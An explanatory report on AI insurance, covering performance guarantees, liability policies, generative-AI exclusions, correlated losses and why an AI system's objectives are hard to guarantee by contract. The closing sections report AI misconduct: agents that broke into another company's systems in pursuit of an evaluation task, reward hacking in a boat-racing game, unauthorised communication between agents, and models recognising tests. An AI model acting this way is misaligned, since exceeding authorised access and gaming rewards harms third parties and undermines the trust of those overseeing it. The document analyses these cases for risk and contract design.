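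Generative AI is harder to insure this way because there may be no single right answer to compare with the model's. Munich Re asks developers to restrict the topics and format of users' requests, and to define in advance what counts as false or harmful output. Many vendors also build on another company's model, which that company can change at any time. If Munich Re detects or expects a serious decline in the underlying model, it may pause the cover, lower the guaranteed standard or charge more. These measures protect the insurer, but a pause could leave customers without cover just as their agents get worse.

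Munich Re also works through other insurers. In *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, Mixides (2026) reported that the specialist insurer Mosaic would sell aiSure cover of up to 15 million euros or dollars. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that each policy's threshold is based on the guarantee the vendor has given its customer.

### Working out a premium

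An insurer can build a premium from three parts:

premium = (probability of failure × loss) + loading for uncertainty + loading for capital.

The first part of the premium is the average payout. The uncertainty loading allows for errors in the estimated probability, and the capital loading pays investors for the money the insurer must keep available for a bad year. A real premium would also include administrative costs.

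Suppose the wholesaler wants cover for every wrong order, and the agent got 2% of orders wrong in tests. With 100,000 orders a year and a payout of $50 for each wrong one, the average payout is $100,000 a year. The insurer adds a quarter of that, $25,000, for uncertainty. It also sets aside $500,000, on which its investors expect to earn 10%, so it adds a capital loading of $50,000. The total premium is $175,000 a year.

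The 2% comes from a test set in which one order in ten was unusual. The agent got 1% of the routine orders wrong and 11% of the unusual ones. But in the wholesaler's business, three orders in ten are unusual, so the agent will get 4% wrong.

| | If use resembles the tests | The wholesaler's actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual orders | 10% | 30% |
| Orders the agent gets wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Average payout | $100,000 | $200,000 |
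| Loading for uncertainty | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Loading for capital | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium | $175,000 | $300,000 |

An insurer that relied on the tests would charge $175,000 and pay out $200,000 in an average year. The agent is as capable as it was in the tests, but its work is harder. Prosiegel calls this covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and distinguishes it from concept drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. For example, a supplier might start packing oranges in boxes of twenty instead of ten while the agent keeps ordering the same number of boxes.

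Even the lower premium is almost as much as the agent's $200,000 annual fee, which helps explain why an insurer would rather cover only errors above a threshold. With a threshold of 3%, the insurer would almost never pay if use resembled the tests, because over 100,000 independent orders, chance alone would rarely move the error rate more than a tenth of a percentage point from 2%.

The insurer would pay if the wholesaler's orders changed. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that the share of unusual orders will rise to 30%, which would raise the error rate to 4% and cost $50,000. The average payout is then $5,000, and the two loadings of $5,000 each bring the premium to $15,000. If the true chance is 50%, the average payout is $25,000 and the insurer loses money. Tests of the agent can't measure how likely the wholesaler is to change what it buys, so the price of this cheaper policy depends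 mainly on the insurer's judgement.

Errors may not be independent either. Munich Re points out that an AI system will repeat a mistake until someone finds and corrects it.

Rare disasters are the hardest to price from tests. Suppose an agent makes a $20 million mistake once in a million orders. At 100,000 orders a year, the average loss is $2 million a year, or ten times the fee. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the insurer would need about three million realistic test orders without such a mistake. Records of real failures could help, but Li, an actuary, warns that agents leave thin audit trails and don't behave the same way each time.

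### Policies that pay after an incident

Several newer policies pay after a specific event or claim, so a good average doesn't rule out a payout.

| Insurer | Buyers | Trigger | Highest limit | How it judges the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | AI vendors and companies that use AI | Measured underperformance, or lawsuits under its liability cover | $50 million | Review of development, tests and past results |
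| Armilla | AI companies and large and mid-sized businesses | Claims over model errors, agents' decisions, leaked data and other listed failures | $25 million | Tests of the model and a review of how the client manages risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Companies that sell or use AI agents | Agent failures, including false output, copied work and leaked data | $50 million | Audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
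| Cowbell | Small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents | An "AI Incident" | None stated at launch | Monitoring, autonomy and governance of the client's AI tools |

Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. Armilla AI (2026) calls the policy "all-risks", but the company chooses its customers. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla avoids covering mental health applications and anything related to medical diagnosis.

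AIUC sells its insurance alongside AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that companies can have their products audited against. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Goldman (2025) that agents carry a bigger liability because their makers promise to do the customer's work. A fourth start-up, Testudo, began selling liability cover to mid-sized companies in January 2026. Its policies cover claims over hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

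A vendor's contract can make its liability insurance much less useful to its customers. A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $200,000, a customer normally can't recover more than that for a breach of contract, even if the vendor has a $25 million policy. A performance guarantee avoids this problem if it creates a debt outside the cap. A policy that the customer buys for its own losses also avoids it.

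Cowbell's policy, which will be available from 1 January 2027, covers the buyer's own losses and claims against the buyer. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that an AI Incident includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The policy can also cover lost payments, the cost of correcting output, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop.

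*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of the company's examples, in which an agent misreads which invoices a business has approved, pays some of them twice and also pays for cancelled orders. One supplier then goes into liquidation, so the business can't get all its money back.

Whether an agent has exceeded its authority depends on what the business authorised. If the wholesaler tells its agent to spend no more than $50,000 on any order and the agent spends $500,000, the breach is easy to prove. If the wholesaler sets no limit, the same order may be within the agent's authority, and the wholesaler would have to rely on another part of the definition to claim, such as inaccurate output. A business with clear written limits should therefore find it easier to claim. Clear limits also suit Cowbell, because it considers an agent's powers and controls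 when it assesses a customer.

Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning through an insurer that the customer's state has not licensed in the ordinary way. Non-admitted insurers have more freedom over prices and wording, which helps when they insure a new risk. But if one fails, the state fund that normally protects policyholders usually won't pay their claims.

Exclusions are harder to compare than triggers because insurers advertise what they cover but rarely publish their full contracts. Small businesses may also get lower limits than the headline figures. For scale, Cowbell offers up to $10 million under a separate cyber policy for companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion (Cowbell, 2026).

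### Fifty-five threats and twenty-six products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, first published in May 2026) is the most systematic comparison of AI threats with the insurance available for them. It covers 55 threats, drawn mainly from security organisations' catalogues, ranging from hallucinations to hidden instructions that hijack an agent. It compares these with 26 insurance products: 14 that explicitly cover AI, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions that insurers add to other policies.

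Three people separately judged each of the 1,430 combinations of threat and product, deciding whether the product covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no visible position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. Of the 461 combinations with a visible position, 52.7% were affirmatively covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded.

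The researchers sorted the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | Hallucinations, copyright infringement, declining accuracy |
| Silent: older policies may or may not pay | Attacks that run up usage charges; employees using AI without permission |
| Actively excluded | AI-generated designs and drawings, under some policies for architects and engineers |
| Outside conventional private insurance | False claims about a company's use of AI; many companies depending on the same underlying model |

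The last tier also includes agents that can read private data, receive untrusted content and send messages out. An attacker can exploit that combination to steal data, so the researchers recommend removing one of the three abilities before relying on insurance. They regard dependence on a shared model as the only truly new problem for insurers, because one fault could cause losses for many policyholders at once.

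The 52.7% describes what insurers advertise, and doesn't mean that they would pay for about half of AI losses. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it or was worded broadly enough to include it, whatever the contract itself said. They call the figure an upper bound and stress that it provides no evidence about claims paid. The percentages also depend on how finely the catalogues divide the threats, since several of the 55 overlap.

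Leung and colleagues also describe a companion study that compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered declining accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. This doesn't necessarily mean that insurers have chosen the wrong risks, because a model that slowly gets worse at valuing batteries is less likely to make the news than a fake video of a finance director.

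### Insurance as a seal of approval

Insurance can signal quality, as Trout argues, if the insurer has examined the product. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, describes the simulation tests behind many AI policies as a "de facto audit" and says that even a small policy can show that an outsider has assessed a risk and agreed to bear some of it. Munich Re suggests that customers do not need to run long trials of a product whose results it has insured.

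The theory of warranties gives this argument some support. Take the earlier failure rates of 2% and 20% and a loss of 100. If an insurer's tests could distinguish good vendors from bad, it would charge good vendors about 2 and bad vendors about 20 for full cover, before loadings for expenses and profit. A bad vendor would then gain nothing by selling insured agents at the good vendor's price of 100.

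If the insurer couldn't tell good vendors from bad ones and had equal numbers of each as customers, it would charge both 11. Both would keep 89 of the 100, so the bad vendor would gain 9 and the good one would lose 9. Good vendors might then stop buying cover, as the owners of good used cars stopped selling in Akerlof's model. The value of the insurer's approval therefore depends on its tests. Berger told Computer Weekly that the assessment also requires openness from the vendor.

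An insurer that tests systems well can still profit from covering a poor one if it charges enough or sets an easy threshold. Munich Re says any type of model is insurable and uses quality to set the price. The wholesaler therefore learns little from hearing that an agent is "insured" and would learn more from the guaranteed error rate and the premium. If one vendor paid $30,000 for a $1 million guarantee and another paid the same insurer $200,000 for an identical one, the wholesaler would have good reason to prefer the first vendor.

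The limits also restrict what an insurer's approval shows about a developer. A $50 million policy would cover the wholesaler's $20 million loss if other customers' claims hadn't already used up the limit. But specialist insurers told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI developers' potential liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. Testudo's chief executive said the largest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. An insurer's willingness to risk $50 million on one of these developers is therefore very weak evidence that it is confident about the developer's worst failures.

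All these insurers benefit if customers treat a policy as a certificate. AIUC's interest is especially direct because it both promotes the standard and sells the insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that AIUC, with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, warned of large unpriced AI risks in ordinary policies. Some people in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The warnings could still be right, but AIUC would profit if others believed them.

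Leung and colleagues say that Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which means they design and sell policies but other insurers pay most or all of the claims. Many of those insurers are in the Lloyd's of London market. They could stop backing an agent that approved bad systems, so agents have a reason to be careful, but losses might take years to appear.

Nobody outside the industry can yet check whether systems that pass an insurer's tests fail less often than systems that don't, because none of the affirmative products in the study has a published record of how its losses developed over time. In mid-2026, Armilla and AIUC had been selling this cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has been able to collect results since 2018, but it doesn't publish losses for its AI cover separately.

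## Why insurers exclude or limit AI losses

The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them, Hindustan Times reported. The industry calls this exposure "silent AI".

Silent AI exists because ordinary policies define their coverage broadly. General liability insurance pays when a business accidentally injures someone or damages their property, and for certain other wrongs such as defamation. If the wholesaler uses AI to write food labels and a shopper falls ill because one omits an allergen, the policy should pay just as it would if an employee had written the label. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) adds that insurance against employment claims may cover a hiring tool that discriminates, and that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI logistics system fails.

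A policy that doesn't mention AI leaves room for dispute over whether it covers losses caused by AI. In an example from National Law Review, an AI tool that writes up medical consultations invents a note, the doctor misses the error and the patient dies. The doctor's malpractice insurance should pay, because the doctor made a mistake. If the tool had fed the false note straight into a prescription, the insurer might argue that the policy didn't apply because no person had made a mistake.

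Insurers dislike silent AI because they may have to pay for a risk they never priced, and that risk could be larger than the one they did price. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that an employee's bad email reaches one customer, whereas a chatbot may give the same bad answer to thousands. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks and responded by excluding them from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

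### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them. The table also includes an exclusion that the insurer W.R. Berkley wrote for its own policies.

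| Exclusion | What it removes | A claim the wholesaler might have to pay itself |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI | AI-written storage instructions cause a fire at a customer's warehouse |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | AI-written catalogue text defames a rival |
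| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | The label without the allergen makes a shopper ill |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Any claim arising out of anyone's use, deployment or development of AI | A customer alleges that a supplier's AI chose the wrong ingredient |

ISO's definition of generative AI includes any model that learns from data and can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, an American association of insurance agents. The definition would almost certainly include the wholesaler's AI purchasing agent. Hiring an outside firm to run it might not help, because the definition doesn't separate a company's own tools from AI services it buys, as Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* notes.

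The words "arising out of" extend the exclusions further. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse to pay for any of the damage.

Berkley's exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so, read literally, an allegation is enough to lose the cover. An allegation also triggers the vendors' copyright indemnities, but there it requires the vendor to defend its customer. Hamilton Select, another insurer, has a narrower exclusion for professional liability, which applies only if the actual or alleged use of generative AI is the policyholder's own. Courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, and, according to National Law Review, policyholders can be expected to argue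 that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is ambiguous.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because Google's AI summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A smaller business that published such a claim might expect its general liability insurer to defend it, but under either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 it could have to pay its own lawyers.

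A separate AI policy may not restore the coverage that an exclusion removes. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found that some of these policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain. One policy defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives". If training has given an agent an objective that no human chose, an insurer could argue that the policy doesn't cover the agent. The customer could reply that humans defined the objective they meant the agent to have.

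### Permission to exclude

By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). The headline overstates the article's evidence. Its main figure comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 records of such exclusions in filings with state regulators up to the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. Each record shows that an insurer may use an exclusion in a particular state, so a company that files one form in forty states could account for forty records without adding the exclusion to any policy.

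An insurer that adopts the standard exclusions may not use them. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, but AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using them, and in November Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. Testudo's co-founder had predicted before the launch that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells cover to businesses that lose theirs.

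Insurers may be cautious about excluding AI because they could lose customers to competitors that don't. More exclusions may still appear as businesses renew their policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Jergler, expects insurers to adopt some version of them quickly, although she thinks some will instead cover AI for a higher premium.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has tried to stop AI exclusions from spreading. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would increase disputes. His main argument, reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), is that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. He told the insurers that Marsh would recommend competitors to its clients if they excluded AI. On 15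 October Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far.

Marsh negotiates for buyers and so has a commercial interest in broad cover, but Studer's argument is a good one for many accidents. An exclusion has a trigger too, and in US law the insurer normally has to prove it. If a warehouse burned down because of a maintenance schedule that an employee had drafted with a chatbot and then rewritten, the insurer would have to show that the fire arose out of the chatbot's part of the work. The argument is weaker for an agent that places orders by itself and keeps a record of them. Marsh accepts in its letter that agents create some "genuinely novel exposures".

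Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that an insurer that can't exclude a risk it doesn't understand might refuse to insure the customer at all. The wholesaler would be better off with a policy that excludes AI than with none.

### Little data and unsettled law

Insurers normally estimate future losses from past claims. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) explains that they have little reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high. An insurer that sells 300 policies and receives no claims in a year can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of a loss on each policy is below about 1%. If each claim pays $5 million, the average yearly payout could be anywhere from almost nothing to $50,000 per policy. More years of data would help if AI systems stayed the same, but the wholesaler's vendor may replace the underlying model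 before the insurer has learned much about it.

Liability insurers must also predict how courts will rule. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product, or how to divide the blame between a developer and its customer. Awards can be large. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. A single ruling can also affect many of an insurer's policies at once. If a state's highest court held that chatbots were products, claims in that state against all chatbot developers would immediately become stronger.

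### Losses that arrive together

Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was more worried about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", such as a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $5 million, and each customer has a 1% chance per year of losing the full amount. On average, ten customers claim each year and the insurer pays $50 million. If the failures are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation (roughly how far a typical year is from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.15 claims, which is about $16 million.

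Now suppose all the customers use the same model and lose money only if it fails. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other.

The table shows how this affects premiums. It assumes that the insurer holds $100 million in the independent case, which would fall short in fewer than two years in a thousand, and the full $5 billion in the shared case. In both cases, premiums supply $50 million of this, and investors provide the rest in return for 10% a year.

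| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly payout | $50 million | $50 million |
| Standard deviation | About $16 million | About $500 million |
| Capital from investors | $50 million | $4.95 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $5 million | $495 million |
| Premium per policy | $55,000 | $545,000 |

Few customers would pay $545,000 to avoid an average loss of $50,000. Better data wouldn't solve this problem, because the insurer in the example already knows the exact chance of a loss.

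Selling more policies wouldn't protect an insurer from losses with a shared cause either. If claims were independent, going from 1,000 to 10,000 policies would reduce the standard deviation from 31% of the average payout to 10%, which is why insurers like to have many customers. But if one cause led to claims on all 10,000 policies, the insurer would lose $50 billion, ten times as much as with 1,000. Insurers can limit correlated losses from hurricanes by insuring houses in places that the same storm won't reach, but copies of an AI model can have the same fault wherever they are used.

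The example is extreme. Customers use AI for different jobs, so one fault would not cost all of them $5 million, and a wholesaler that limits its agent's spending might lose very little. The insurer could also spread its policies evenly over five unrelated models, which would reduce the loss from any one of them to $1 billion. It couldn't spread them much further, because a few developers supply most of the models that businesses use.

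Even a small shared risk makes total payouts much more variable, though. Suppose each customer has a 0.9% chance of an independent failure and a 0.1% chance of a failure that hits every customer at once. The average payout is still about $50 million, but the standard deviation is nearly $160 million, ten times as high as with independent failures alone. An insurer would be unlikely to learn this from its claims records, since there is a 99% chance that ten years would pass without a shared failure.

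### What developers can buy

The largest developers need far more cover than a wholesaler. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through its broker, Aon. According to Dey's summary of the report for Reuters, another source put the figure significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. Kalinich said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models.

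Insurers also feared "nuclear verdicts", their term for exceptionally large damages awards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI had therefore considered insuring itself by setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. It had also discussed forming a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

A captive can make a developer's promises more reliable, because it sets money aside for claims when the developer might otherwise spend it on computers. It also avoids moral hazard, since the developer still bears its own losses. But a captive doesn't add an outsider's money or judgment. If OpenAI put $1 billion into one, customers would learn that OpenAI could pay $1 billion, but not whether an independent insurer trusted its models.

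Anthropic also buys conventional insurance. One of its job advertisements lists cover for its directors, cyberattacks, technology errors, property and accidents. The role includes designing "alternative risk-transfer strategies" for emerging risks, a phrase that usually refers to arrangements such as captives.

In its draft prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic warned that its existing insurance might not be enough for harm from misuse, high-risk uses or its models' own behaviour. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company calling the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving". Anthropic added that it might not be able to buy some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". It also warned that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

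Like the prospectus's other warnings, these passages describe what might happen, and they don't show that insurers have refused Anthropic any particular policy. They are consistent with what Aon and Testudo have said about the largest developers. Anthropic still sold $81.3 billion of shares on 18 November, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The new shareholders will bear part of any loss that Anthropic's insurers don't cover, up to the value of their shares.

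### Limits in the billions by 2030

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is more optimistic. It argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. The report proposes an "AI insurance stack" with eight parts: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract design, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims management.

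In the 1890s, insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire risk. Later, in the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong. Both produced knowledge that a single insurer would have struggled to gather. Shared records of AI failures could help in the same way, because an insurer with 300 policies could learn from the claims of all its rivals. Cyber insurance also became easier to buy as incidents accumulated, although Econofact expects AI to be harder to insure because it is more complex and changes faster.

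The report warns that AI agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so incidents are getting more severe, and that dependence on a few developers could cause correlated losses. It doesn't assume that time alone will solve the problem.

Insurers could use catastrophe models to estimate how large those correlated losses might be, but someone would still have to provide the money to cover them. This is feasible for a few billion dollars. If fifty insurers and investors shared the $5 billion loss in the example equally, each would pay $100 million, well below what Kalinich said insurers could absorb from one company. They might want to be paid more for taking this risk than for covering hurricanes, because a failure that discredited a leading AI model could reduce the value of investors' other holdings just as they had to pay the claims. A hurricane has little effect on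 the world's stock markets.

The report treats the worst cases separately, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. For these it suggests purpose-built arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens, special liability rules and government backstops. Its forecast of coverage limits in the billions therefore applies to insurance for agents' more ordinary failures.

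## Why an AI system's goals are hard to write into a guarantee

The guarantees described so far pay out after an event such as a wrong order, a copyright suit or an injury. None pays merely because an AI system has the wrong objective. The wholesaler might well want a guarantee that did, since it could then have received a payout for its discount-seeking agent months before a supplier exploited the fault.

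To enforce such a promise, the wholesaler would have to prove something it cannot see about the agent. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s as "incomplete contracts".

### What a court can check

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, modelled two firms whose managers each put effort into a joint project. Each manager sees what the other has done, but neither can prove it to a court, so they can't make payment depend on it. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, who later worked on similar contracts, credit Grossman and Hart with first distinguishing what the parties can observe from what they can verify.

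In a model that Hart and Moore published in 1988, the contract has a similar gap even though the parties know in advance which good they will trade. They can't make the price depend on what the good turns out to be worth to each of them, because no court can verify that.

Some terms are also too complicated to write into a contract. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) gives the example of a power station built beside a coal mine. The station needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to predict which will matter. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of ash, and it can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the station has no good alternative.

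In Grossman and Hart's theory, when a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of the asset decides what happens. If a publisher wants a second print run that its contract doesn't mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. The power station could therefore protect itself by buying the mine. Hart also describes a milder version used by investors in start-ups, whose contracts often give them more control if the company's earnings fall below an agreed figure. The contracts rely on earnings, which investors can prove, because they can't prove that a founder is running the company badly.

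### Making the parties tell the truth

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, replied that a well-designed procedure can often get round these gaps. In their simplest example, a buyer will need a particular good that nobody can describe yet. Under the contract, the seller will later offer a good, and the buyer may either take it at a price equal to the right good's value or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller earns money only by offering the right good, so a court never has to know which good that was.

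Their more general method makes one party state what an outcome is worth and lets the other challenge the statement. Suppose an agent is worth $100,000 to the wholesaler, but the wholesaler claims a value of only $60,000 to get a lower price. The vendor challenges the claim, and the wholesaler must pay a large penalty. The vendor then offers the wholesaler a choice between the agent for free and $70,000 in cash. A wholesaler that valued the agent at $60,000 would take the cash, and the vendor would have to pay a penalty twice as large for a false challenge. This wholesaler takes the agent, which exposes the lie. Since the wholesaler can foresee this, it tells the truth from the start and nobody pays a penalty.

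A court needs to see only which option the wholesaler picked. But the method relies on large penalties, which American and English courts often refuse to enforce. In its basic form, it also requires the parties to commit not to renegotiate. Both parties must also know the facts by the time they make their statements. The wholesaler could be caught lying because it knew what the agent was worth. If neither the vendor nor the wholesaler knows the agent's objective, neither can reveal it.

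The method also can't recover facts that no longer affect anyone's gains. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks. The colour is perfect proof of effort, but the buyer doesn't care about it, so the parties can use it only if they wrote it into the contract beforehand. A vendor's training records are a little like the widgets' colour. They may show whether the vendor looked for unintended objectives, but the wholesaler should name the checks it wants before it signs.

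### Rewards as contracts

Developers run into the same difficulty when they train a system. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the same targets without finishing the race. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to the pay terms in a contract and argues that both have gaps for much the same reasons. The last column applies some of these reasons to the wholesaler's agent.

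| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | The designers can't either | Nobody considered that suppliers might inflate their list prices |
| Drafting takes time and money | So does engineering | The vendor knew reliability mattered but built no measure of it |
| A court can't verify some facts | No known method can teach some goals | "Buy as a careful employee would" |
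| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the reward | The vendor planned to fix faults after the first complaints |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A guarantee about an AI system's goals is therefore an incomplete contract about the result of a reward that was also incompletely specified.

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs supply the missing terms. If a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and a vase appears in her path, she will walk round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she could lose money or her job if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A court could later order the robot's vendor to pay, but that would not add the missing term to the robot's training.

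Guaranteeing whatever is easiest to measure is not always safe either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a garage that paid its mechanics for each completed repair, which led them to tell customers they needed repairs when they didn't. Similarly, a vendor that had to pay compensation only for late orders could train its agent to put punctuality ahead of price.

### Drafting the clause

Suppose the wholesaler's lawyer writes, "This model has no objective other than those specified." The first difficulty is deciding what to specify. If the contract copies the vendor's training objective, which is savings against list prices, the discount-seeking agent complies with it. If the contract specifies "good stock at the lowest total cost", the lawyer must add honesty, reliability, legality and everything else that the wholesaler takes for granted. The vendor couldn't write that list as a reward function,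 and the lawyer is unlikely to do better.

The word "objective" is also a problem because it can cover intermediate steps. To buy oranges, the agent must first obtain a price list, which is an objective that nobody specified. The lawyer could make an exception for aims that serve a specified one, but this would excuse some very bad behaviour. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI said they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Limiting the exception to lawful and authorised steps would deal with this, but the clause would then be a promise about the agent's conduct rather than its goals.

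To prove a breach, the wholesaler would need evidence that distinguishes the intended objective from others that lead to the same orders. Its purchase records can't provide this evidence as long as list prices are honest. The vendor holds nearly everything else that might help, including the training records, the model and any reasoning the agent wrote down as it worked.

Even the vendor may not know what goals its system has. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four causes of the attack in its models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating had increased during a training run, and wrote that rewarding them "may have contributed" to what happened. It believes the unauthorised communication came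 from training agents to cooperate. Although OpenAI had the model, the logs and good reason to investigate, it identified these causes only by searching its records after the attack, and still expressed parts of the explanation as beliefs.

A cautious vendor might therefore promise only that, "to its knowledge", the model has no other objective, a qualification that sellers of companies often use. This promise is easier to enforce, because an internal email could prove a breach. But the buyer gets no compensation for objectives the vendor never discovered, so the vendor has a reason not to look for them. Without the qualification, the vendor is also liable for objectives it doesn't know about, but its willingness to accept that liability is evidence only of its confidence in the model.

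If the wholesaler managed to prove a breach before the agent had placed any bad orders, it might still have a claim for the agent's lower value. The amount would depend on how likely the wrong objective is to cause a loss, and nobody has the data to establish that probability in court. If the possible loss is $2 million, a 5% chance makes the agent worth about $100,000 less, while a 0.1% chance lowers its value by only $2,000.

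The contract could fix the damages in advance, but American courts enforce such a clause only if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the harm. The vendor would argue that $20 million for a fault that had hurt nobody was a penalty. A refund or a replacement model would be easier to defend, but would give the vendor much less reason to worry about the model's goals.

### Tests, conduct and audits

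The lawyer could replace the clause about objectives with one that a court can verify. The simplest is a promise that the agent has passed a named test. The wholesaler could ask for the results or pay someone to repeat the test, and could get a refund if the vendor had misreported the results. But the test shows only how the agent behaved under test conditions. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and good behaviour in a test doesn't show what their goals are.

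A model's behaviour can also depend heavily on the instructions and software around it. After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises the computer systems around it. With the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it was without them. A test result may therefore not hold for a customer that builds its own software around the same model.

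Prohibited conduct makes a better trigger. The contract could guarantee that the agent will not enter a computer system without permission, delete records or spend more than $50,000 on an order. Logs can show whether the agent did any of these things, and the wholesaler can keep its own copies. The damages are the losses that follow. Cowbell's policy already relies partly on this kind of trigger, because itref​ers to an agent exceeding its authority.

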